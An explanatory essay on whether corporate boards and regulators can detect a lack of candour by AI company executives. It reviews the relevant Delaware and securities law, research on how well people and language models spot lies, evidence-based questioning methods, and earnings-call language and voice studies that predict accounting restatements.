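# Can boards and regulators detect when AI lab executives are not being candid?

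## Candour, and who is supposed to check it

Leaders of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, regularly make statements about how safe those models are. Directors, investors, government agencies and the public rely on these statements, often to make decisions, such as whether a board should approve a release or an agency should investigate. Candour means giving those entitled to information the facts they need for their decision, including unwelcome facts they did not ask about. Whether boards and regulators can detect a lack of candour is an old problem in corporate governance, and AI companies have made it more important.

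The main difficulty is that executives control most of the information that boards and regulators see. A Delaware judge, Laster (2023), ruling in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, quoted an estimate that boards meet roughly six to ten times a year, while senior officers deal with the company continuously. Directors can therefore monitor only what officers report to them. Shareholders were suing the company's former head of human resources, who argued that officers had no legal duty of oversight. Laster ruled that they do. Officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own area, and either deal with warning signs or report them upward. But Laster noted that directors may learn of an officer's failure only "after a corporate trauma has occurred", and a plaintiff has to prove bad faith to win. The duty gives executives a reason to be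 candid, but it doesn't give directors a way to tell whether they have been.

### Four things that look alike from outside

The board of an invented AI company is meeting to decide whether to release a new model. The chief executive tells the directors, "The model passed its safety review." Here are four versions of the facts behind that statement.

In one, the chief executive read the review that morning and knows the model failed, so the sentence is a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the most widely accepted definition of lying as making a statement to another person while believing it to be false and intending the other person to believe it. The sentence would still be a lie if the model had passed and the chief executive wrongly thought it had failed, because this definition doesn't require the statement to be false.

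Now suppose the model did pass, but on the third attempt, after staff removed a test it had failed twice. The chief executive knows this but doesn't mention it. Everything the board hears is true, but the directors are left with a false impression. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, use "paltering" for actively using true statements to mislead, and distinguish it from passively omitting relevant information. Some philosophers would call both lies, though the standard definition excludes them. The difference between paltering and omission matters little to a board, and "misleading omission" can cover both.

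Courts do hear cases about omissions of this general sort. *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, a case summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, describes a suit against the chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting company. Shareholders alleged that the chief executive, while renegotiating a merger, did not tell the board about a proposal for a potential fivefold increase in executive pay. A lower court dismissed the claim, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2020 without deciding whether the allegation was true.

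An executive who is honestly mistaken can make the same false statement as one who is lying. For example, a chief executive might repeat the head of safety's report that a model had passed its tests, when neither of them knew that the testers had accidentally loaded last month's version.

The hardest case to classify is a belief shaped by self-interest. For example, the reviewers disagree about an ambiguous result, and a funding round depends on releasing the model this week. The chief executive reads the report, settles on the favourable interpretation and sincerely believes it. A perfect lie detector would clear this executive, as it would the one who made an honest mistake.

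If the directors approve the release, they may run much the same risk in all four cases, but the remedies differ. Harsher penalties for lying would not help when the problem is the wrong model version, and better record-keeping might not stop a determined liar. To tell the cases apart, a director would need the review file and some evidence of what the chief executive had read.

American securities law has a partial way round the problem of reading minds. The main authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had filed a registration statement, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. In it the company wrote that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later sued over alleged kickbacks, and investors sued over the statement of belief.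 The Court's answer depends on what kind of statement the company made:

- A false statement of material fact creates liability even if the company made it innocently.
- A sincere opinion that turns out wrong does not create liability by itself.
- An opinion that the speaker did not hold counts as a false statement of fact, since it misreports the speaker's own belief.
- A sincere opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis, for instance that it never consulted a lawyer or that its lawyers had advised the opposite.

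The last rule is the useful one when self-interest shapes what an executive believes, because investors don't have to show that the executive had private doubts. They have to identify what inquiry the company did or did not make, and what contrary evidence it held.

A board should expect more candour from executives than securities law requires. In one of the Court's examples, six senior lawyers approve a practice and a junior colleague doubts it. The company can state its opinion to investors without mentioning the doubt. Directors deciding whether to release a model may well want to hear from such a doubter. Under the agency rules that Laster applied, officers must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts they have reason to know the board would want.

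### Which safety claims anyone can check

Leaders' statements about safety also differ in what would settle them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past event | "The model passed review in March." | Dated results, the version tested, the sign-off | Now |
| Current practice | "We monitor all internal use of the model." | Logs, system settings, spot checks | Now, but the answer goes out of date |
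| Risk judgement | "The risk of catastrophic harm is low." | No single record; a checker can examine the evidence, the reasoning and any dissent | Perhaps never |
| Forecast | "No model will be able to do this before 2029." | Events; until then, a comparison with the company's internal forecasts | On the date |
| Promise | "We will not release a model this capable without stronger security." | What the company does when the condition arises; until then, budgets and staffing | When the condition arises, if it does |

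Much of what people most want to know about AI safety falls in the lower three rows, where a checker can't simply look up the answer in a file. Executives can also most easily be wrong about these matters while sincerely believing what they say.

But a risk judgement often includes a fact that can be checked. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a chief executive who believes the company's televisions have the highest resolution because they use a patented technology that competitors lack. The belief is an opinion, but whether the company uses such a technology is a matter of fact. Similarly, "we believe the risk is low because outside experts tested the model for six weeks" contains a claim about who tested what and for how long, which a director can check even if they can't assess the risk.

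Detail also helps a board judge a claim. The Court observed that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a more careful investigation than "I believe we have enough supply on hand to meet demand". When an executive makes a general claim like the second, the board can ask for specifics like those in the first. If the executive can't provide them, the directors have learned something about the basis for the claim, but not whether anyone meant to mislead them.

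### What each checker may demand to see

Directors have a very broad legal right to see company records. Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, any director may examine the company's books and other records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company objects, it has to prove that the director's purpose is improper. Duane Morris' *Director access to corporate books and records*, a law firm's note on a 2019 ruling, quotes the court's description of these rights as "virtually unfettered". In practice, though, somebody has to have written the record down and the director has to know to ask for it, so a part-time director who has never heard of the removed test won't ask for its results.

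The same section gives shareholders much less. Their fixed list of records includes board minutes, materials provided to the board for its decisions, and annual accounts, but not executives' emails to one another. To obtain other specific records through this procedure, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. The company may also black out material that it considers unrelated to the request. In the McDonald's case, the company blacked out half a sentence in a memorandum about its response to harassment complaints, a redaction that Laster called improper.

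The audit committee is made up of the directors who oversee a company's accounts, internal controls and outside auditor. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* requires stock exchanges to refuse to list a company whose committee does not meet set requirements, including independence from management. The U.S. Code lets the committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and requires the company to pay for them. That could help directors who don't want to depend on the chief executive's account. The committee must also have a channel for anonymous complaints from employees, but the law requires it only for accounting and auditing matters, so an engineer may not be able to use it to report a skipped safety test.

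The outside auditor reports directly to the audit committee, according to FindLaw's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence*. Auditors ask for ledgers, contracts and bank confirmations, and can refuse to give the accounts a clean opinion if management withholds this evidence. But their job is to check the accounts, and a company could misdescribe its model testing for years without putting a wrong number in its financial statements.

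Financial analysts, who study companies for investors, have no right to see internal records. They read public filings, compare them with other information and question executives on conference calls. Independent evaluators such as METR, which test models or check safety claims, have mostly worked with whatever access a company agrees to give.

Regulators can have the strongest powers to check what executives say. An agency may be able to demand documents, take testimony under oath or inspect premises, but only where a statute allows it. In the United States, a knowingly false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. Like directors, though, officials have to know what to ask for, and they usually know the company less well.

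How much of this applies depends on the company's legal form. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It must now follow the audit-committee rules, and the *Omnicare* rules cover its registration statement for the sale, including any material statement about safety. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a possible listing but had made no final decision on timing, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). A private company can set up an equally strong audit committee, but the listing rules don't require it to. Its large investors get the information their contracts entitle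 them to, and the public gets what the company chooses to publish or what some other law requires.

Nonprofits have no shareholders who could demand board minutes or sue over a fall in the share price. State attorneys general supervise them instead. The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 was a nonprofit board.

### How to measure a test for deception

Since checkers see so little directly, researchers have looked for signs of deception in what people say and how they say it. We need four measures to judge how well a test based on these signs works, and expense claims make a simple example.

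Suppose a firm receives 1,000 expense claims, of which 20 are deceptive. The base rate, the share of all claims that are deceptive, is 2%. The firm uses software that flags 16 of the 20 deceptive claims, a true positive rate of 80%. The software also wrongly flags 98 of the 980 truthful claims, a false positive rate of 10%.

That sounds like a good test. But it has flagged 114 claims in all, and only 16 of them, or 14%, are deceptive. About six out of every seven flags point at an honest employee. In general:

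share of flags that are correct = (base rate × true positive rate) ÷ [(base rate × true positive rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

If half of the 1,000 claims were deceptive, the same software would flag 400 deceptive claims and 50 truthful ones, and 89% of its flags would be correct. The share of correct flags therefore depends on the base rate of deception, which nobody knows for AI executives' safety statements. An accounts department can recheck 114 receipts without much harm, but directors who accuse a chief executive on a false alarm may do lasting damage to the company.

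Many tests give each statement a score, and the user decides how high a score should count as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more deception but produces more false alarms. AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is the chance that the test ranks a random deceptive statement above a random truthful one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Say two deceptive expense claims score 9 and 5, and three truthful ones score 7, 3 and 2. Of the six possible pairs of a deceptive and a truthful claim, the deceptive claim scores higher in all but one (5 against 7), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a test with a good AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when deception is rare.

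## Experiments on how well people spot lies

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on how well people distinguish lies from truths, and people usually do only slightly better than guessing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 published and unpublished documents, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. The judges were right 54% of the time on average. In most of the experiments, half the statements were lies, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

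In a typical experiment, about 40 people judged 16 recordings, each of a different stranger and lasting just under a minute. The judges had no training or equipment and could not check anything.

People in the experiments correctly classified 61% of true statements but only 48% of lies, so their true positive rate for detecting lies was 48% and their false positive rate was 39%. Bond and DePaulo's figures imply an AUC of roughly 0.57. Suppose a director judged 1,000 statements by executives at these rates, and 50 of the statements were lies. The director would flag about 24 of the lies and 367 of the true statements, so about 94% of the accusations would be wrong. Real directors accuse people far less often because they don't have to judge every statement, but they presumably miss more lies as a result.

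Accuracy also varied little from study to study. No group of judges averaged above 73%, and the occasional high scores mostly came from small samples, where luck matters more. Bond and DePaulo point out that people's ability to detect lies is a larger effect than most that social psychologists study. The ability is still too weak for a board to act on safely.

Several of their more detailed findings apply to boardrooms. In 19 studies, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, were no better than people without that experience at judging the same statements. Watching the speaker's face didn't help much either. People who saw silent video were right about 50% of the time, compared with 53% or 54% for those who could hear the speaker. People who read a transcript did about as well as people who could listen, so a director who misses a meeting and reads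 a full transcript may be nearly as good at spotting lies as one who attended.

Judges who had seen a speaker before were right 56% of the time, against 52% for those who hadn't, but people also tend to give familiar speakers the benefit of the doubt. Judges who talked with the speaker rated 65% of statements as true, compared with 56% for onlookers. Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so an honest chief executive whose job is at stake could easily make a bad impression.

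### Why the signs are so weak

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 possible cues differ between liars and truth-tellers. Many of the cues had little or no connection with lying, although much popular advice on spotting lies assumes that liars give themselves away through their behaviour. There was essentially no link between lying and avoiding eye contact, which people around the world believe is a sign of it. Liars were, however, somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and told less compelling stories. Their accounts also contained fewer ordinary imperfections, such as a speaker correcting a detail halfway through.

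Some cues were stronger when people badly wanted to be believed. In those cases, liars' voices were higher than truth-tellers' by about 0.59 standard deviations on average, so a randomly chosen liar would have a higher voice than a randomly chosen truth-teller about two times in three. A director listening to one chief executive can't conclude much from that, especially since an honest person's voice may also rise under pressure.

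Even these modest differences may be overstated. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used simulations to show how small studies and journals' preference for positive results could greatly inflate the apparent strength of cues to lying.

One common explanation for why people do so badly is that they look for the wrong signs, in which case teaching them the right ones should help. Another is that the right signs are too faint for anyone to use. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared the two and mainly supported the second. People's intuitive judgments followed the valid signs more closely than their stated beliefs about lying would suggest. Hartwig and Bond concluded that lie-catchers have more to gain from getting liars and truth-tellers to behave differently than from learning a better list of signs.

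### Why people assume honesty

The communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory offers an explanation for why judges believe so many lies. According to the theory, which he summarises in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, people normally believe what others tell them without considering whether it might be false. Levine regards this as useful because conversation would hardly work without it, and because most people are honest most of the time, so believing them usually gives the right answer. However, liars can take advantage of it.

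Experiments may overstate how alert people are to lies, because asking "was that a lie?" raises the possibility that it was. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that without such a prompt, people's accuracy at detecting lies as they hear them approaches zero.

According to the theory, people can become suspicious because of an obvious motive to lie, a dishonest-seeming manner, an inconsistent story, a conflict with known facts, or a warning from someone else. A speaker's manner is the least reliable of these, for the reasons above. The others depend on what the listener knows about the situation. A director has reason to ask more questions if she knows that a funding round depends on this week's release, or if the head of security has described the testing differently from the executive.

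Bond and DePaulo describe a 2002 study in which Park and colleagues asked people how they had discovered a lie. Few mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They had typically found out days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or other people. In Levine's theory, confessions are also an important way that lies are discovered.

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, argues that people make informed guesses rather than believing automatically. When a statement offers few useful clues, they rely on what they know about the setting, and in most settings people are honest. Verschuere and Shalvi (2014), in *The Truth Comes Naturally! Does It?*, question the other half of the theory, that speakers are honest by default. They suggest that lying may be the automatic response when it brings a large personal gain. If so, a board should be less ready to assume honesty when an executive's bonus or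 position depends on the answer.

Directors shouldn't necessarily distrust everything. In *Response*, Stel and van Dijk (2021) describe experiments in which they made some participants distrustful, and those participants became less accurate at judging both lies and truths. Levine thinks suspicion helps where deception is common or especially harmful, and mostly creates false alarms elsewhere. Street and Levine disagree about the listener's mental process, but on either account a director needs some outside information to know when suspicion is worthwhile.

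### Do the experiments use the wrong lies?

A common objection to these experiments is that the lies are trivial. A student who lies to a stranger for a few minutes risks almost nothing, while an executive who lies to a board could lose their career. Fear or guilt might make the executive's lie easier to spot.

Bond and DePaulo found that speakers' motivation to be believed made little difference to how well people spotted their lies. Judges were right 53.9% of the time in studies that gave speakers a reason to want to be believed, and 53.4% of the time in studies that didn't. In 20 studies that varied motivation within the same experiment, lies by motivated speakers were slightly easier to detect. Researchers have also used murderers' lies and criminal interrogations, and Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy for high-stakes lies stayed within a few points of 50%.

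This doesn't fully answer the objection, since a laboratory reward is tiny beside a chief executive's pay. The pitch result also suggests that some cues get stronger as the stakes rise. But executives have advantages that students lack. They can rehearse, and in experiments that varied preparation, judges found planned lies a little harder to detect. Executives may also have told the same story many times, or come to believe it.

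Bond and DePaulo also worry that, to isolate the effect of words and behaviour, researchers remove most of what people use to catch lies in ordinary life. Judges can't telephone a witness or look up a record, and they often don't know what the speaker stands to gain. This worry seems more important for boards, because the experiments are good evidence about what a director can learn by watching an executive talk for a few minutes, but much weaker evidence about what the same director could find out in a month.

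### Experienced auditors listening to chief executives

*Improving Experienced Auditors' Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives* (Hobson, Mayew and colleagues, 2017) describes a more realistic test of 31 auditors. They had an average of 24 years' experience, and most were current or retired partners or directors at audit firms. The test material came from earnings calls, where executives discuss their company's results and answer analysts' questions.

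Each auditor read a short description of four companies and their financial statements, then read each company's chief executive's answers to about the first five minutes of questions. Some also heard the audio. The auditors marked anything suspicious and decided whether fraud was likely. The researchers drew the calls from five fraudulent companies and five others with similar financial warning signs, and told the auditors that half the companies were frauds. They counted a company as fraudulent if it later issued a restatement (a formal correction of its published accounts) that involved fraud or led to a regulatory investigation or a class action. They couldn't be sure that every chief executive had known about the problem.

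Half the auditors were also told that one useful cue was cognitive dissonance, described as the discomfort people feel when they say something they know is untrue. They weren't told how to recognise this discomfort in a person's words or voice.

| Auditors | Frauds correctly identified | Non-frauds correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 43% | 83% |
| With the instruction | 70% | 72% |

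Without the instruction, the auditors were right 63% of the time overall, which is better than most groups in the older experiments. But nearly all of that success came from clearing honest companies, and they did no better than chance on the frauds.

Hobson and colleagues think experience had taught the auditors to avoid false alarms. An auditor who suspects fraud has to do extra work, may go over budget and may lose the client, and is seldom rewarded for being right. Mark Peecher, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois news service that auditors learn over time "that you ought not to cry wolf". With the instruction, they may have felt free to take their doubts seriously. The instruction didn't help a separate group of audit students, who identified about half the frauds with or without it. Peecher thinks it works only for people who already have the experience and ability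 to use it.

A jump from 43% to 70% is impressive, and it might tempt a board to give its audit committee the same instruction. But consider 1,000 companies of which 50 are frauds. At the rates in the table, uninstructed auditors would flag about 22 frauds and 162 honest companies. Instructed auditors would flag 35 frauds and 266 honest companies. Either way, only about 12% of the flagged companies would be frauds. The instruction would catch more fraud at the cost of many more false alarms. (The drop in accuracy on honest companies, from 83% to 72%, was not statistically significant, so the real cost could be smaller.)

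The choice of calls probably helped as well. The researchers already had software scores for the dissonance in each executive's voice. They picked eight of the ten companies because the frauds scored much higher than the non-frauds, then added two that went against the pattern. The cue mentioned in the instruction was therefore unusually likely to work on these recordings. With only ten companies and 31 auditors, the study needs to be replicated on calls not selected this way.

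For a board, I'd argue the most useful result is a less prominent one.

In the fraudulent companies' calls, instructed auditors marked 32% of the sentences about the subject of the fraud, while the other auditors marked 21%. Both groups marked about 15% of the remaining sentences. Listening closely gave the auditors some idea of where to look next, but not of what they would find.

### Language models as judges

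Language models have no clients to lose, but their judgments of honesty can still be biased. In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which AI models, playing more than 19,000 simulated participants, judged recordings of people lying or telling the truth. In one experiment, the models correctly identified 86% of lies but only 20% of truths because they judged most speakers to be lying. With equal numbers of lies and truths, their overall accuracy would have been about 53%. When the statements were about the speakers' friends, the models tended to believe the speakers instead.

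Models have improved a great deal since then and may now do better. But if a recording contains only faint signs of lying, even a more capable model has little evidence to judge from. A board would probably learn more by giving a model the company's test records and asking where they conflict with what the chief executive said.

### Asking questions with evidence in hand

That sort of comparison is the basis of the strategic use of evidence, a method that has worked much better in experiments. An interviewer who already knows some relevant facts keeps them back at first, asks the person for an account, and then compares the account with the facts. The method relies on liars tending to avoid or deny incriminating details, which honest people have less reason to leave out. A liar who doesn't know what the interviewer knows may then contradict the evidence. If the interviewer reveals the evidence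 at the start, a liar can make up a story that fits it.

Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested the method in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006). Eighty-two police trainees each interviewed a mock suspect who was either lying or telling the truth. Trainees who had learned the method judged correctly 85% of the time, compared with 56% for those who hadn't. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when trained interviewers questioned them, so the training had made their lies easier to spot, which is what Hartwig and Bond later recommended.

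The 85% figure comes from one fairly small experiment in which every interviewer had relevant evidence to use. Boards often have no such evidence. A director's main difficulty is getting a test log or an internal message, and the method doesn't help with that.

Suppose, though, that a director of the invented AI company from the previous section has obtained the testing log. It shows that the model failed its safety review twice and passed only after staff removed a test. The director could proceed like this:

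1. Check the log before the meeting. Confirm that it covers the right model and that the removed test mattered.
2. Ask for a full account: "Take us through the review from the first run to the last."
3. Ask narrower questions that cover the known facts without revealing them: "How many times did you run it? Did anything about the tests change along the way?"
4. Ask what the chief executive's answers are based on, and who else was involved.
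5. Show the log and ask about any differences.

Step 3 matters because a general account might leave out the removed test for innocent reasons, such as lack of time, but a flat "no" to a direct question about changes is harder to explain. Step 4 has to come before the director shows the log, because afterwards an executive who knew about the removed test could claim never to have heard of it. Specific questions also take the chief executive away from any prepared presentation.

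A contradiction still doesn't prove a lie. The chief executive may have relied on a summary that left out the failures, or may sincerely think the removed test was faulty. The director can check both possibilities by asking for the summary, the accompanying emails and the reasons staff recorded for dropping the test. If the log came from an employee who spoke in confidence, the director should get the same record through an official request before showing it to anyone, since the document might identify the source.

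Unlike police interviewers, directors have to keep working with the person they question. Trying to catch executives out at every meeting would soon make them guarded. A board could avoid this by routinely asking for a full account of every major safety review and regularly checking a few of the answers against the records. Honest executives would lose little, and an executive tempted to leave something out couldn't know which answers the directors would check.

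## Earnings calls before restatements: what executives' words and voices showed

Quarterly earnings calls have two advantages over laboratory experiments for studying deception. The speakers are real executives with a lot to lose, and some companies later restate their accounts, so researchers can go back to the calls about the faulty accounts and look for differences in how the executives spoke.

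For *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), Larcker and Zakolyukina began with 29,663 transcripts of calls that American companies held between September 2003 and May 2007. They extracted everything the chief executive (CEO) and chief financial officer (CFO) said on each call, because those two are the most likely to know whether someone has manipulated the accounts. After dropping very short contributions, they had 17,150 calls with CEO remarks and 16,032 with CFO remarks.

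### When does a call count as deceptive?

Nobody has a list of which executives lied on these calls, so Larcker and Zakolyukina treated a later restatement as a sign of lying. Because many restatements correct innocent errors, they tried four ways of picking out the serious ones.

| Label | What had to accompany the restatement | Chief executives' calls with this label |
|---|---|---|
| Non-trivial | A serious weakness in internal controls, a change of auditor, a late filing, or a Form 8-K (a notice of a major event) | 2,325 (13.56%) |
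| Irregularity or accounting issue | An irregularity, or a problem with revenue or core expenses of a kind that tends to hurt the share price | 1,627 (9.49%) |
| Irregularity | The company's own mention of fraud or irregularity, an official or independent investigation, or a class action | 1,355 (7.90%) |
| Enforcement | A release by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charging the company or its executives with fraud or a material misstatement | 274 (1.60%) |

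All four are imperfect signs that an executive lied. A restatement shows that the accounts were wrong, but the chief executive may have believed them, perhaps after being deceived by a subordinate. Larcker and Zakolyukina assume that the executives knew the accounts were wrong, and they list this assumption among their study's limitations. Even an SEC fraud charge may name the company without naming the person who spoke on the call.

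The labels are also too broad. When a company restated its annual accounts, Larcker and Zakolyukina labelled all four quarters deceptive. They also applied the label to everything an executive said on a call, typically about 2,900 words for a chief executive, although only one answer about revenue might have been false.

The labels miss a lot of deception. Calls about a fraud that nobody discovered count as truthful. The share of chief executives' calls labeled deceptive under the loosest definition fell from about 20% in 2003 and 2004 to 4% in 2007, partly because problems in the later accounts had had less time to come out. A call that included a lie about a product or a merger also counts as truthful if the accounts were right.

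If these errors are random, they make any test look weaker than it is, but they might not be random. If investigators are more likely to pursue executives who sound boastful, boastful language would predict enforcement even if those executives lied no more than anyone else.

One of Larcker and Zakolyukina's results suggests that the labels do capture some deliberate deception. Their method worked better on chief executives whose shares and options gave them more to gain from a higher share price, and so a stronger motive to mislead investors.

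### From word counts to a score

Larcker and Zakolyukina measured the length of each executive's remarks and counted words in 18 categories, including pronouns, negations, mild and extreme emotional words, hedges, and appeals to shared knowledge such as "you know" and "everybody knows". Most categories came from a standard psychological dictionary, and the researchers created a few others after reading ten transcripts from quarters that companies later restated. They adjusted the counts for the length of the remarks and ignored word order and context.

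A logistic model then turned the counts into a probability:

probability of a deceptive label = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The score is a constant plus the sum of each count times its weight. A computer chooses the weights that best fit the calls with known labels. If a weight is positive, more words of that kind make the label more likely.

The individual weights are small. Under the enforcement label, each extra word of extreme positive emotion from a chief executive, such as "fantastic", raised the odds of the label by about 4%. (The odds are the chance that a call has the label divided by the chance that it doesn't.) An extra 29 such words multiplied the odds by about 3.5, but a typical chief executive used only about 19 on an entire call. If a call had a 1.6% chance of the label, an otherwise identical call with ten more of these words would have about a 2.4% chance.

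A model with 19 weights can fit chance patterns in the data, so Larcker and Zakolyukina used cross-validation, testing the model on calls they hadn't used to fit it. They split the calls at random into ten groups, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. They did all of this ten times with different random splits and averaged the 100 results.

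They report that the models beat a random guess by 6% to 16%. These percentages are how far the models' AUC, a measure of ranking, exceeded the 0.5 expected from guessing, so they don't mean that 56% to 66% of calls were classified correctly. The AUC for chief executives ranged from 0.57 under the loosest label to 0.63 under the enforcement label. For finance chiefs it ranged from 0.58 to 0.67. The lowest scores are no better than the roughly 0.57 implied by experiments with unaided human judges, although the tasks are very different.

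The improvement under the enforcement label may be because that label includes fewer innocent mistakes, or because the worst frauds have more effect on how executives talk.

### Did the model recognise deception or particular people?

Larcker and Zakolyukina acknowledge a weakness in randomly splitting calls between the data used to fit the model and the data used to test it. A fraud usually affects several quarters, so one executive's deceptive calls could end up in both sets. Suppose a chief executive says "you know" constantly and the company later restates four quarters. Fitting the model on three of those calls could increase the weight on "you know", and the fourth could then count as a correct detection when the model had only matched a personal habit.

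To check whether personal speaking habits explained the result, Larcker and Zakolyukina subtracted each executive's average word use on earlier calls without a deceptive label, then refitted the models. The models still beat guessing by 6 to 14 points of AUC for chief executives and 6 to 12 for finance chiefs, so personal habits probably don't explain the whole result.

However, some of the words linked with deception changed. Appeals to shared knowledge, such as "you know", had been among the strongest signs for both kinds of executive, but were no longer significant. For chief executives, using "I" less and negations more than usual became signs of deception. Extreme positive words remained a strong sign. Judging whether a chief executive says "you know" too often would require knowing how often that person normally says it.

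A stricter test would fit the model on one set of companies and test it on different companies in later years. That is close to the situation of a director or regulator assessing a company that nobody has caught yet.

### Chief executives and finance chiefs gave different signs

In the main results, deceptive chief executives used more extreme positive words and fewer anxious words. Larcker and Zakolyukina had predicted more anxious words, on the theory that liars feel guilty or afraid. They suggest that the chief executives were controlling what they said.

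Finance chiefs' speech fitted the guilt theory better. On deceptive calls they tended to talk for longer and use more negations, and under the enforcement label they used more extreme negative words. Under the looser labels they also used more words expressing both certainty and doubt, which makes it hard to use either alone as a warning sign. Chief executives with a background in accounting didn't talk like finance chiefs, so professional training doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two roles.

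Some of the signs also changed between versions of the research. Stanford's business school publicised an earlier draft in which the models beat guessing by 4% to 6% (Stanford GSB, 2010). It reported that chief executives who were hiding something said "I" less and used more impersonal pronouns. In the main results published in 2012, neither sign was significantly linked to deception by chief executives.

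The researchers also expanded some of the word lists with synonyms from a database, and "awful", "tremendous" and "unbelievable" ended up on both the extreme positive and the extreme negative lists. A model that ignores context counts "awful" the same way in "an awful quarter" and "an awful lot of new customers".

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a regulator flags roughly the top tenth of chief executives' calls. Larcker and Zakolyukina's results for that threshold are as follows:

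| | Loosest label | Enforcement label |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 13.56% | 1.60% |
| True positive rate | 14.35% | 24.69% |
| False positive rate | 9.45% | 9.92% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 19.33% | 3.93% |

Under the enforcement label, 274 of the 17,150 calls were deceptive. The regulator would flag about 68 of those and miss the other 206. It would also flag about 1,674 of the 16,876 remaining calls. So for every call it flagged that led to an SEC charge, it would flag about 25 that didn't.

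The model ranks calls better under the enforcement label, but a much smaller share of its flags are correct because so few calls have that label. For a hypothetical test that catches 60% of deceptive calls and wrongly flags 40% of truthful ones, about 19% of flags would be correct if 13.56% of calls were deceptive, but only 2.4% would be correct if 1.6% were.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Under the enforcement label, the model classified 89% of calls correctly at the threshold in the table, but labeling every executive honest would have been right 98.4% of the time.

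The scores could still help someone decide where to look first. A flagged call was about two and a half times as likely as an average call to involve an enforcement case. An agency that could review the accounts of only a tenth of companies would find more problems by starting with companies whose calls were flagged than by choosing at random. It would need to keep the list private, since nearly all the executives on it would have done nothing that led to a charge.

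The agency could also start from the accounts themselves. Larcker and Zakolyukina compared their word-based models with five that used financial data, and theirs usually did as well or better on the looser labels. But on the enforcement label, one financial model reached an AUC of 0.73, against 0.66 for the model based on finance chiefs' words on the same calls. The financial model used items such as changes in unpaid customer bills and unsold inventory. This was the most demanding comparison because other researchers had designed that model to predict enforcement cases.

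### Could investors have made money from it?

Larcker and Zakolyukina also tested whether a high deception score predicted a falling share price. Each quarter, they fitted the model to earlier calls and used it to score the new ones. They formed an equally weighted portfolio of the companies with the highest scores and held each stock for three months. The portfolio covered February 2004 to August 2007.

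Most versions of the portfolio based on finance chiefs' words returned 4% to 11% a year less than standard risk factors would predict, but no version based on chief executives' words had a significant shortfall. The poor returns disappeared when the researchers gave bigger companies more weight, so small companies seem to account for the result.

This was a better test than random splitting in one respect, because the model always scored calls from a later period than the ones used to fit it. But an investor at the time couldn't have done the same, because fitting the model in early 2004 would have required knowing which 2003 calls discussed accounts that companies would later restate, and many of those restatements were still years away. A regulator applying the method to current executives would have the same problem.

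### Questions that executives don't answer

Checking whether executives answered the question may be a more useful way to judge candour than counting their emotional words, which is indirect. Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), in *Non-Answers During Conference Calls*, searched transcripts for phrases that signal a refusal, an inability to answer or a promise to follow up. About 11% of analysts' questions got such a reply.

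Executives may decline to answer for reasons other than deception. Gow and colleagues found that companies facing more competition were less willing to answer, which suggests that many executives are protecting commercial secrets. Saying "We don't disclose that" is also somewhat candid, since it tells the analyst that something is missing. Changing the subject or giving a misleading answer may do more harm, and a search for phrases of refusal would miss both.

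Unlike a deception score, a non-answer gives directors a specific question to pursue, and they usually have the right to see the records that would answer it. If an analyst asks how many safety tests a model failed and the chief executive declines to say, a director can ask for the number the next day.

### Listening for stress in the voice

Transcripts leave out pitch, pace and tremor. Hobson, Mayew and Venkatachalam (2012), in *Analyzing Speech to Detect Financial Misreporting*, looked for vocal signs of cognitive dissonance, or discomfort at saying something false. They used commercial software based on Layered Voice Analysis, which scores recordings for various emotional states.

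Hobson and colleagues first tested voice-analysis software in the laboratory, on recordings of people who had misreported and people who had told the truth. The software's dissonance scores for the early part of each recording were related to four other measures of dissonance. The researchers then scored chief executives' voices on earnings calls and found that the scores helped predict which companies would later issue restatements involving irregularities. They put the accuracy at 11% better than chance. Adding the voice scores to accounting data also improved the predictions.

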